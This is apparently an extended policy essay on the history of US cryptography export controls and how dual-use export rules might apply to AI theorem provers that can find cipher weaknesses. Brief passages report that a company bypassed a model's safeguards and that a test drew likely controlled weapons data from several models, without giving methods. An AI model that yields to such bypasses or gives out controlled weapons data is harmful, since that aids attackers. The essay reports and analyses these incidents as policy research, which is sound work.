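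Inman had meanwhile sought stronger legal powers. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a federal board restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, and people who disobeyed could have gone to prison. The nearest precedent was the Atomic Energy Act, which makes data on nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen using public sources. But Congress and the Carter administration wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade, and the bill did not advance. The nuclear precedent was not very encouraging either, because a court had stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then lifted the order after a newspaper published similar information.

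That left persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included university mathematicians and the NSA's chief lawyer. It considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it proposed a trial on these terms:

- The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
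- It would reply promptly and explain any request for changes as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Nobody had to submit a paper or accept the result.

Davida was the only member to dissent, arguing that a voluntary system could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

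The NSA objected to few of the papers it reviewed. By 1982 it had handled about 46 and found a security problem in two. By 1984 it had received about 200 and challenged nine (4.5%), of which the authors changed six and withdrew three. In 1989 a spokeswoman put the approval rate at about 93%, so the share it objected to may have risen slightly. The published accounts describe some of the changes as minor but give almost no other detail about what the agency wanted removed.

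A policy study for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM 1994) found no long-term chilling effect on research. The NSA even seems to have once helped Shamir and other researchers get a secrecy order lifted. But in 1989 Davida still thought the agency had bullied academics. The low number of objections does not settle whether research suffered, because it leaves out papers that people decided not to write.

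Wallerstein gives three reasons why the arrangement suited cryptography. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the papers because it used cryptography itself. Very few papers caused the agency any difficulty. Even so, the NSA worried that one "blockbuster" result might get out, because authors were circulating their drafts while the agency read them.

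An episode in 1989 showed that the review system could do little to stop a determined leaker. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption in software, and Xerox showed it to officials while seeking an export licence. Xerox executives said the NSA preferred that the paper not be published, though the agency said it had no record of a review. One of Merkle's colleagues gave a copy to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). Merkle disapproved, but Gilmore had broken no criminal law. Inman later recalled that the review system fell apart as uses of cryptography multiplied, although the National Research Council still described it as running in 1996.

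### The length of a key

The NSA had more success with standards, because companies and banks usually buy what the government has approved. In the mid-1970s the National Bureau of Standards was preparing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) notes that IBM's early version had a 128-bit key. Declassified documents show that the NSA later tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56.

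Key length matters because an attacker can always try every key. A 40-bit key, the usual limit for exported software in the early 1990s, has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key, the length used in DES, has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours. It used a machine it had built for less than $250,000, which tested about 90 billion keys a second and had tried about a quarter of the possible keys when it found the right one. The table shows how long the machine would have needed, at the same speed, to try every key of other lengths. On average, a search finds the right key after trying half of them.

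| Key length | Where it came up | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Usual export limit in the early 1990s | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | The NSA's preference for DES | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES as adopted in 1977 | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | Limit proposed in 1995 for exports with a spare key for the authorities | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | IBM's early version of DES | About 10²⁰ years |

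Inman has since said the aim was a level of encryption that would protect people and companies from everyone except a country prepared to make a dedicated effort. The cipher was well designed, and some of the changes the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened it against a method of attack that few outsiders then knew about. But its key was short, so the best attack was to try every possible key. This took so much hardware that in the 1970s only governments were likely to attempt it. Academic critics put the price of a DES-breaking machine at around $9 million in 1976, and by 1998 a small non-profit could afford one.

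The NSA was less candid about this in public. In written answers published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), it said it had never imposed or attempted to impose any weakness on DES, which is hard to reconcile with its request for a 48-bit key. It also cited a Senate report that had judged DES adequate for at least five to ten years. That estimate was about right, but banks had built DES into their equipment and were still using it long after that.

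### Encryption on the Munitions List

The State Department kept most encryption products on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, so companies needed licences to export them. It decided each application with advice from the NSA. According to ACM, officials wanted to keep the strongest systems out of foreign hands, to know which products they might one day have to break, and to keep most of the world's traffic unencrypted. An agency that intercepts millions of messages has to sort them before it can read the interesting ones, and even a weak cipher makes the sorting much harder.

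In 1992, after talks with software publishers, officials agreed to approve certain ciphers quickly if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. Products that only confirmed a user's identity or protected a password got easier treatment because they didn't hide messages.

The NSA told Abernathy that it approved over 90% of the encryption products that the State Department referred to it. But a company that expected a refusal would weaken its product first or not apply, so the approval rate doesn't show how strict the controls were. The agency also knew of no US firm that the rules had stopped from using strong encryption at home. Firms that wanted to sell abroad, however, had to maintain two versions of their software or give everyone the weak one. Netscape offered its browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and 40-bit encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez,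 broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using the idle time of ordinary office computers.

It is hard to say how much business US companies lost. ACM points out that France allowed only ciphers it had registered, and that South Korea, Taiwan and China banned private encryption, so those markets would have been difficult under any US policy. But a study in March 1994 counted some 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries, and foreign customers who wanted encryption stronger than 40 bits could increasingly buy it from non-US companies.

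Free software was harder for the licensing system to control because it had no seller. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that brought public-key encryption to home computers. Copies soon spread online and abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years as a possible arms exporter and dropped the case in early 1996 without charges. A conviction would have frightened other programmers, but the government could not have recalled the copies already in circulation.

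The rules also treated paper differently from disks. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing the source code of several ciphers, then ruled that a floppy disk containing the same code was a munition. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book the next year. In 1997 volunteers in Europe bought printed copies of the code for a later version of PGP, scanned several thousand pages, corrected the errors and compiled a working program that nobody had exported electronically.

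From 1993 the Clinton administration tried to allow strong encryption while keeping the government's access to encrypted communications. It proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypted telephones. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. Investigators with legal authority could get both halves and decode the calls. The government planned to let companies export the chips, and it adopted the design as a voluntary standard in 1994 even though almost all the public comments opposed it. Few people bought telephones to which the government held the keys, and foreign buyers had even less reason to buy them.

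### Bernstein and Junger in court

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel J. Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and two C programs, and later translated the programs into English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that all three forms needed a licence. After he sued in 1995, they decided that the paper did not need one.

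President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in December 1996, while the case was under way. This encryption was no longer legally a weapon, but the rules still treated it more strictly than other software. Other programs were exempt if they were publicly available, came from fundamental research or were already on sale abroad, but encryption programs were not exempt on any of these grounds. Posting an encryption program on the internet counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from getting it.

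Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, wrote the opinion for a divided panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco. It held that the rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which US courts almost never accept. The government had argued about the danger of ciphers, but the decision depended on how the licensing system worked:

- Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific test.
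- They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, and after a referral there was no time limit.
- An applicant could not ask a court to review the final decision.

Fletcher reasoned that source code counted as speech because programmers write it for people to read as well as for computers. A computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. This reasoning would still allow a narrower law with clear criteria, short deadlines and appeals to a judge.

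The ruling did not last long enough to test that. On 30 September 1999, an order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, signed by Hug (1999), withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute over a textbook called *Computers and the Law*. Commerce officials decided that Junger could export a printed chapter containing encryption code but would need a licence for the electronic version. The trial judge found that such code was not expressive enough for constitutional protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit disagreed and sent the case back for further argument. It did not decide whether national security might still outweigh the right to publish.

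In January 2000 the Commerce Department began allowing companies to export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single technical review. People could put source code on the internet if they told the government where to find it. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but so did years of lobbying by software companies and the growing supply of strong encryption from abroad. Because the government relaxed the rules first, no final judgment established how far it can restrict the publication of code. The relaxation has lasted, though. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but he got no support from the Bush administration and dropped the idea within weeks.

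### What the delay was worth

Some officials who defended the controls did not expect to stop strong encryption for ever, so its presence on everyone's phone today does not show that the controls failed. ACM sets out their argument that it mattered how soon good encryption spread. Breaking into a protected network for the first time is usually far harder than keeping up with changes to one that an agency can already read, so each extra year of access makes the next year's access easier. It also gives the agency time to develop other methods.

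Publication also had drawbacks that officials rarely discussed in public. According to Wallerstein, the NSA was then designing equipment to last until 2030, and some machines from shortly after the Second World War were still in service, so a published idea could shorten the life of a great deal of hardware.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay the controls caused. Inman said decades later that the new ciphers had spread much more slowly than the NSA feared, because outside government "there was no demand". People who did use them often made mistakes that let an agency read their messages anyway. If hardly anyone wanted encryption in the 1980s, restricting it achieved little then. The controls probably mattered more in the 1990s, when millions of people began using web browsers and many of them got only 40-bit keys.

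NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned in a study that weaknesses in civilian networks might themselves threaten national security. Hellman had told Stanford's lawyer much the same in 1977. Inman eventually came to agree. Citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that in hindsight he would have asked how quickly strong encryption could reach companies, instead of worrying about its effect on the NSA's collection.

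### FREAK and Logjam

Export-grade encryption caused trouble long after the law that required it was gone. In the 1990s, engineers built weak options, including 40-bit ciphers and 512-bit public keys, into the protocol that secures web traffic so that American and foreign browsers could connect to the same websites. Many server operators never switched these options off after the export limits ended in 2000. Leaving them on seemed harmless because two modern machines would always use something stronger.

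In March 2015 researchers announced an attack they called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade RSA, and the server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject the key because it didn't request export-grade RSA, but a bug made several widely used browsers accept it. The attacker then factors the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and can read or alter the traffic. Many servers kept using the same weak key for a long time, so factoring it once could expose many victims' traffic. When the researchers first checked, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply such a key.

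Logjam, which followed in May, used a flaw in the protocol itself to attack Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on keys in a similar way. Most of the affected servers relied on the same few 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of preparation for one of those primes, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

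The bug and the protocol flaw were ordinary mistakes, and engineers could have turned off the old options years earlier. But the mistakes were dangerous only because software still supported the weak keys. A rule meant to help one government read foreign traffic ended up helping anyone with $100 read traffic, including that of Americans.

### A cipher program and a prover

Some of this history applies quite directly to automated reasoning. A Lean proof is readable text, like Bernstein's C programs, and the arguments that protected his code would probably protect a mathematician who posts a proof or the source code of a search program. Model weights are harder to classify, but since nobody reads them, they are more like the machine code that Fletcher distinguished from source code. As with PGP, one upload would be enough to spread an open prover, and no prosecution could undo it.

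One difference is that ciphers are easier to measure than provers. Officials could limit the number of bits in a cipher's key, and everyone agreed on what 40 bits meant. A prover has no equivalent number, because its strength also depends on the search program and the computing power available to it.

Controls on provers would also have a different purpose. In the 1990s officials mostly wanted to stop foreigners from protecting their messages, so that the NSA could keep reading them. Restricting provers because they could be used against encryption would be an attempt to stop people from breaking messages. Civilian security, which counted against the 1990s controls, would therefore be a reason for restriction. It would also be a reason against restriction, because the same provers can verify encryption code.

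Voluntary review would also have to cover many more papers. The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 equal more than seven years' output of the field the NSA was reviewing in 1982. Most had nothing to do with encryption, but a reviewer would have to check each one to confirm that. But a handful of companies now produce many of the most sensitive results, and it is easier to reach an understanding with them than with every university.

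The biggest practical difference is that PGP ran on home computers, while the strongest provers run on their developers' machines. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that officials were applying rules written for the transfer of an identifiable item to a service that anyone can call at any moment. It was obvious what had left the country when the export was a floppy disk, but with a hosted model the export could be the weights, each answer, or the ability to get answers.

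## How dual-use lists apply to each part of a proof system

Export law is clear about some parts of a proof system but offers almost no guidance on others. Officials work from dual-use lists, which cover goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses and may need an export licence. Neither the US list nor the EU's has an entry for theorem provers, but both have entries for encryption and for tools that break it, and some provers might fall under the latter.

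A mathematician who posts a proof on GitHub almost never needs a licence, but it is much less clear whether a company needs one if it keeps a prover's weights secret and sells access worldwide, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

### From an international agreement to a licence

Most Western dual-use lists are based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 member states. It replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from communist countries. Members adopt entries by consensus, usually each December, and then write them into their own law. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

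The Commerce Department put the December 2015 changes into US law the following September, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). One change moved tools that defeat encryption from the general encryption entry to a separate one.

Wassenaar decides by consensus, so one member can block a new entry. However, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the EU's 2025 list also covers risks on which EU governments could agree unanimously but the international bodies could not. EU members may also keep national lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other members can then require permission to export the same items. One EU country could therefore list provers, and others could follow without a vote in Wassenaar.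 China is not a Wassenaar member and keeps its own lists.

An exporter has to classify its product by comparing it with the entries. In the code 5D002, the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, and the D for software. An A stands for equipment and an E for technology, which here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. If an entry fits, the exporter looks up the destination to see whether it needs no licence, qualifies for a standing exception, or has to apply for a licence. Most commercial products fit no entry, and US companies can send those to most countries without a licence.

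### Entries for encryption and for breaking it

Entries 5A002 and 5D002 cover equipment and software that use encryption above a certain strength to keep data confidential. They cover ciphers like AES when the key is longer than 56 bits, the length DES used in 1977, and RSA when the modulus is longer than 512 bits. The entries also name newer families of schemes, including those based on lattices.

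These thresholds take in nearly all modern encryption, so the entries need exceptions to stay manageable. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the US controls, gives the example of a vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda. The machine's main purpose is to sell drinks, so it falls outside 5A002. The encryption entry in the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list excludes authentication, digital signatures and data integrity checks. Under wording like this, a program that only signs messages with HAWK would not count as controlled encryption.

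Tools for attacking encryption have their own entry, 5A004, and 5D002 covers software that does the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* describes "cryptanalytic functions" as those designed to defeat cryptographic mechanisms to obtain secrets such as passwords, keys or the original text. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) implements the Wassenaar controls under the same numbering.

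This definition has no threshold in bits and applies regardless of the user's motive. A program that recovers a HAWK signing key seems to fit it, even though HAWK itself falls outside the encryption entry. The definition exempts functions specially designed and limited to protect against viruses and intrusions, but not those that test whether a cipher is safe.

The entries control technology more narrowly, covering only the part that is "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. The Bureau illustrates this with a product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Techniques A, B and C get the product to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes it past 400, so only D and E are "required". In the attack on HAWK, the step that finds the scheme's hidden symmetry would be like D, while linear algebra and the general theory of lattices would be like A, B and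 C, since people use them for many other things.

### Exclusions for published work and research

US export rules exclude most publicly available software and technology. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines material as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough, as is sending a manuscript to a co-author, a journal or another researcher with the intention to publish it.

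Encryption software has an extra condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* describes how public source code leaves the rules after its author emails officials. Since 2021 the regulation has required that email only for non-standard cryptography, such as a home-made cipher. The Bureau defines "encryption software" by its ability to encrypt or protect information, so it is unclear whether codebreaking software counts. Either way, the source code should be outside the rules if its author publishes it openly and sends any required email.

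A second exclusion covers unpublished research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* expressly includes mathematics. Results stay outside the rules if researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion ends if they decide to keep a result restricted or proprietary.

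The Wassenaar Arrangement exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning work that seeks fundamental knowledge without a specific practical aim. EU law follows that wording, and an intention to publish may not be enough to qualify for an exemption. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier get an export licence before publishing a paper on how bird flu could spread between mammals. A court upheld the requirement the next year, but a higher court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds.

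### Classifying the six items

Lean's checker is the easiest of the six parts to classify. Because it checks proofs, which is neither encryption nor codebreaking, and its source code is public, it is outside the US rules and exempt in the EU. Even a company's private checker would match no current entry.

Mathlib is exempt for the same reason. Proposed changes to it are also public from the day a contributor opens them, so reviewers in different countries can discuss a proof before it is merged. Even if Mathlib were private, most of its contents would fail the "required" test, because a general theorem about lattices is not peculiarly responsible for any one attack. The EU list that took effect on 20 November 2026 added "certain libraries" under information security, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. AEB, which sells export-compliance software, does not identify them. The term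 could mean libraries of reusable code, but Mathlib would still be exempt because it is public.

A prover with open weights is also outside the US rules if anyone may download the file and pass it on. It is debatable whether weights are software or technology, but the exclusion covers both. A model that its developer calls open may fail the test of unrestricted circulation if users must apply for it or are forbidden to share it. A company that privately retrains an open prover to attack ciphers has made a new item and would have to classify it separately.

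The government could narrow this exclusion by changing the regulation, as it has for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Those files remain controlled even after somebody posts them online. Weights are also files that a machine uses directly, so officials who wanted to control open provers might copy that approach.

Whether the lists cover a prover with secret weights depends on the word "designed". A model that its owner trained mainly to recover keys would probably fall under 5A004 or 5D002. A general model that writes software, answers email and also broke HAWK is much harder to classify. US rules on "specially designed" items let a developer show that it built something for general purposes, but the developer needs documents from the time of development. A company whose training plans included cipher-breaking exercises would have a weaker case.

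SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, suggests looking for such signs at each stage of development. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required". Training data can reveal more about a developer's purpose, because people usually choose and label it with a goal in mind. SIPRI also finds that governments interpret these terms differently, so the same weights might need a licence in one member state but not another.

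How the lists apply to paid access from abroad is even less certain. In advisory opinions since 2009, the Bureau has treated a customer's remote use of software on a US server as a service, not as an export of the software. EU law is stricter, since making listed software available electronically to someone outside the EU can count as exporting it. Even in the United States, the answers a customer receives may be exports. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, sent to a customer in Brazil, contains no controlled technology, but a working program that recovers cryptographic keys might.

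Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the exporter in such a case is the company that runs the model, because it controls access, and that civil penalties can apply even if a customer tricked the model. It also argues that an answer written for one customer is not "published", even when the model learned from public sources. The authors' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, asked models from four US developers plain questions about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, and the test did not cover encryption.

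A company could not easily classify each answer before sending it. It would need to know the customer's nationality and location, which people can lie about, and whether the same information was already public. Blocking every question related to a controlled subject would avoid the problem, but it would also stop engineers from using the system to verify their encryption code.

The last item is an unpublished proof that an encryption scheme has a weakness. If the researchers intend to publish it, US law treats it as fundamental research, and they can send drafts to colleagues abroad. Anthropic's sharing of its lattice papers with outside cryptographers two weeks before publication fits this pattern. If they decide to keep the proof secret, the export rules apply, and they have to check whether it is controlled technology. A method like the one that broke HAWK-256 would clearly help someone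 develop a codebreaking tool, but a theorem that leads only to an attack of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would hardly help at all.

Cautious researchers who withhold a dangerous method may need a licence to discuss it with a foreign colleague, even though publishing it would take it out of the rules. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 raise this problem, because the companies are withholding their methods. It is also unclear how the exclusion for published work applies when publication is delayed. The regulation allows a temporary delay to protect patent rights, but does not mention a delay of some months while engineers replace a broken cipher. A paper that goes through voluntary government review counts as "intended to be published" only when its authors release it in line with the review.

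| Item | US rules | EU rules | Is the answer settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean checker | Published software, outside the rules | Exempt as public | Yes |
| Mathlib | Published, outside the rules | Exempt as public | Yes |
| Prover with open weights | Outside the rules if anyone may pass the file on | Exempt on much the same condition | Mostly; restrictive licences cause doubt |
| Prover with secret weights | Usually no licence, unless its owner designed or modified it for codebreaking | Similar, but members can add national entries | No, for general models that can break ciphers |
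| Paid access from abroad | Remote use is normally a service, but answers may be exports | Electronic access to listed software can be an export | No |
| Unpublished proof of a weakness | Outside the rules if the authors intend to publish; perhaps controlled if they keep it secret | Exempt if it is basic research; intending to publish may not be enough | No |

### Controls that need no list entry

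Governments can also restrict exports that match no entry on a dual-use list, based on who will receive them and why. In the United States, these "catch-all" controls date from the early 1990s. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that an exporter needs a licence for any US item if it knows the item will help someone develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Being aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing, and an exporter cannot avoid the rule by deliberately ignoring the facts. Officials can also put an organisation on the Entity List, after which exporters may need a licence to send it even ordinary products.

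US citizens, residents and companies also may not support such weapons work anywhere in the world, even if every tool they use is foreign or public. An American who used an open prover to help design a missile would break the law, even though the prover was free to export. In December 2022 Congress gave the government authority to restrict their support for foreign military, security and intelligence services as well. CSET points out that this power could apply even when an AI system is too widely available to control. It could cover an American paid by a foreign intelligence service to look for weaknesses in ciphers.

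The EU has catch-all export controls for weapons of mass destruction and for military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Some members have stricter rules. In Flanders and Wallonia, exporters need permission even if they merely have grounds to suspect one of these uses (European Commission, 2026). Codebreaking is not itself one of these uses, so a catch-all control would apply only if the codebreaking were part of a weapons programme or military project.

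Another US rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export, even if it happens in conversation. This is called a deemed export. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals, so employers need to know an employee's immigration status as well as their nationality. An article in Just Security warns that AI companies may already be making deemed exports, because many of their staff are foreign nationals and their internal models may have fewer safeguards than public ones. Universities and defence contractors handle the same risk with written plans for screening staff, logging access and protecting data.

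The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not the machine code that a computer runs. Showing a model's weights to a foreign engineer may therefore be a deemed export if the weights are classed as technology, but not if they are treated like machine code. For a laboratory that recruits worldwide, this classification could matter more than the limits on what it may send overseas.

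The quickest tool is an "is informed" notice. If officials see a risk of a prohibited use or user, they can tell a company, in writing or orally, that a particular export now needs a licence. The notice binds only the company that receives it, and officials can issue it without first consulting the public or amending the list.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced AI models, giving officials up to 30 days to examine a model before its release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Bureau sent Anthropic an export-control directive to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The directive was the first use of export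 controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had cooperated with officials and did not go to court. It also changed its privacy policy so it could collect citizenship information, which would help it obey a similar order without cutting off everyone.

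The legal basis is uncertain because the letter was not public when Hoefer analysed it in mid-June. It seems most likely to have been an "is informed" notice, which HSF Kramer says the Bureau is using more often. But such a notice usually depends on a prohibited use or user, and hacking is not among the weapons uses that CSET describes. Reports also conflict about why officials acted. Another company had told them it had bypassed Mythos's safeguards, but Anthropic called this a narrow misunderstanding, and a researcher who saw the work described it as defensive. A later report, from a single source, attributed the order partly to fears that a China-linked group had gained access, but Anthropic says officials never raised that with it.

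Customers had no warning. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government because its Canadian teams lost access. The order concerned hacking, but a general model is a single product, so anyone using either model to write Lean proofs would also have lost access.

Hoefer identifies two possible reasons for controlling a model. The first is that it gives an adversary something other models don't. The second is that it has a sensitive ability, even if similar models are freely available. Applying the first test requires detailed, current knowledge of everyone's models. The second is easier to administer and lets officials act before it is too late to take an ability back, but it could cover nearly every advanced model. For provers, the first test would require officials to check whether open models could also have found the attack on HAWK, while under the second,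 Mythos Preview's success would be enough to justify control.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, already tests frontier models before release. Hoefer mainly objects that no published standard links the center's findings to restrictions, so a company cannot tell beforehand which result would lead to an order.

### Attempts to put AI itself on a list

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the Commerce Department broad power to list emerging technologies. Before listing one, officials must consider whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect US developers, and whether the control would slow the technology's spread. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that controls on most AI software would do little good by these criteria, which is why officials have mainly restricted hardware and listed only a few niche, closed AI programs.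 Listing a prover would also be hard to justify, since teams in China are already formalizing major theorems and US engineers need provers to verify their software.

The department can still act without waiting for Wassenaar. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 774* has a special series of entries for unlisted items that offer a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that officials want to control for foreign policy reasons. The Defense and State Departments have to agree. In January 2020 the Bureau used this series for software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images. The entry specified how the software collected samples, adjusted the images and matched objects, so companies could tell fairly easily whether it covered their product.

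The Biden administration made a much broader attempt in its last days, in January 2025. The new entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It left out open weights and closed models less powerful than the best open model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

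The number of training operations would have been a poor measure of a prover's ability. A common estimate of that number is six times the model's parameters times its training tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, like AutoReal-Prover, trained on 18 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 7×10⁹ × 18×10¹², or about 7.6×10²³ operations. That is less than a hundredth of the threshold, yet AutoReal-Prover proved about half of the seL4 theorems in its test. The threshold also left out computation after training, such as the billion tokens Mythos Preview used on seven-round AES.

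On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft includes technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. A prover would most naturally be covered as a model or an agent rather than as mathematics, so its treatment would depend on how the final list defines those categories. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreign customers could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The US order of June, by contrast, cut off access to models whose weights had never left their owner.

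The Chinese draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so a prover that people can already download would be free to circulate. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which means the first release of an open prover might still need permission. Under US rules, publication normally removes that need. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

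### The intrusion-software entry

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members tried to control another kind of software that both attackers and defenders use. European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The new entries covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate spyware, and the technology for developing it, but not the spyware installed on a victim's phone.

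The trouble was that the definition of "intrusion software" covered harmless demonstrations of a phone's flaws as well as spyware. The current US text defines it as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also extracts or alters data or makes a program follow outside instructions. If a researcher in Berlin had written a small program that escaped a phone's protections and opened the calculator, explaining the technique to the manufacturer in California could have been an export of controlled technology.

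The Commerce Department published a draft US version in May 2015. Security companies and researchers objected strongly because they often have to share details of an attack with colleagues in several countries within hours, and could not wait for a licence each time. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how to comply with Japan's version. The US government dropped its draft and asked the other members to renegotiate.

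In December 2017 they exempted the sharing of technology for two purposes. "Vulnerability disclosure" covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. "Cyber incident response" covers exchanging information with people dealing with an attack. The United States took nearly eight years to adopt the controls, which it did in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), with a further licence exception for many legitimate exports.

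The entry had some use against its original targets because it let governments refuse export licences. In 2016, Italy revoked the broad export permission it had given Hacking Team. But that was Italy's decision, and another member could have let the same company keep exporting.

Cryptographers do not have the same protection, because the exemptions for disclosure and incident response cover the intrusion-software controls but not the entry on codebreaking. Someone who finds a weakness in a foreign cipher and wants to warn its designers privately has to rely on the research exclusion or a licence exception. This caused little trouble when codebreaking results were rare and researchers published nearly all of them. It will matter more if AI companies often find weaknesses that they don't want to publish immediately.

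### What a definition of a dangerous prover would need

A definition based on finding formal proofs would not cover the general model that broke HAWK. The 5A004 entry is closer because it describes what a tool does to encryption, but it applies only to tools "designed" for that purpose, and nobody designed Mythos Preview to break HAWK. To include such a model, a definition would have to depend on measured ability. It would also have to cover the model together with its search program and a stated computing budget, because the same weights can be harmless with one hour of computing and dangerous with a thousand.

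Cryptography has a unit of measurement, the bit of security. The attack on HAWK-256 removed 26 bits and the one on seven-round AES fewer than 10, each for about $100,000 of computing. A list entry could apply to a system that removes at least 20 bits from a scheme that had survived public review, for that amount and without expert help. Of these two results, only the one on HAWK would qualify.

This would still be a rough test. Nobody's data depended on HAWK-256, while the loss of a few bits of security from a cipher that banks use could matter far more. Results also depend partly on luck, since one copy of Mythos rejected the idea that another copy used to break HAWK. Officials would have to run many trials and weigh each result by how close it came to a practical attack. Tests that use only known weaknesses would not measure how well a model finds unknown ones, because the known ones may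 be in its training data. New schemes with hidden flaws would help, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

A fixed score would also become outdated as free models improved. The abandoned US rule of 2025 avoided this by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one, and an entry for provers could do the same. Officials would need to repeat the comparison every few months, but Wassenaar meets only once a year, so governments would probably have to agree on a testing method and let a technical body update the threshold.

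Verification and disclosure would need exemptions from the start. The intrusion-software exemptions depend on what people are doing with the information and whom they give it to. That approach suits provers because an engineer testing ML-KEM and a spy attacking it may ask the same question. An exemption could cover work by the people who maintain a scheme, reports to them, and proofs that their code meets its specification. Some attackers would pretend to qualify, so the company running the prover would have to check who its customers were, at least for requests about schemes in use.

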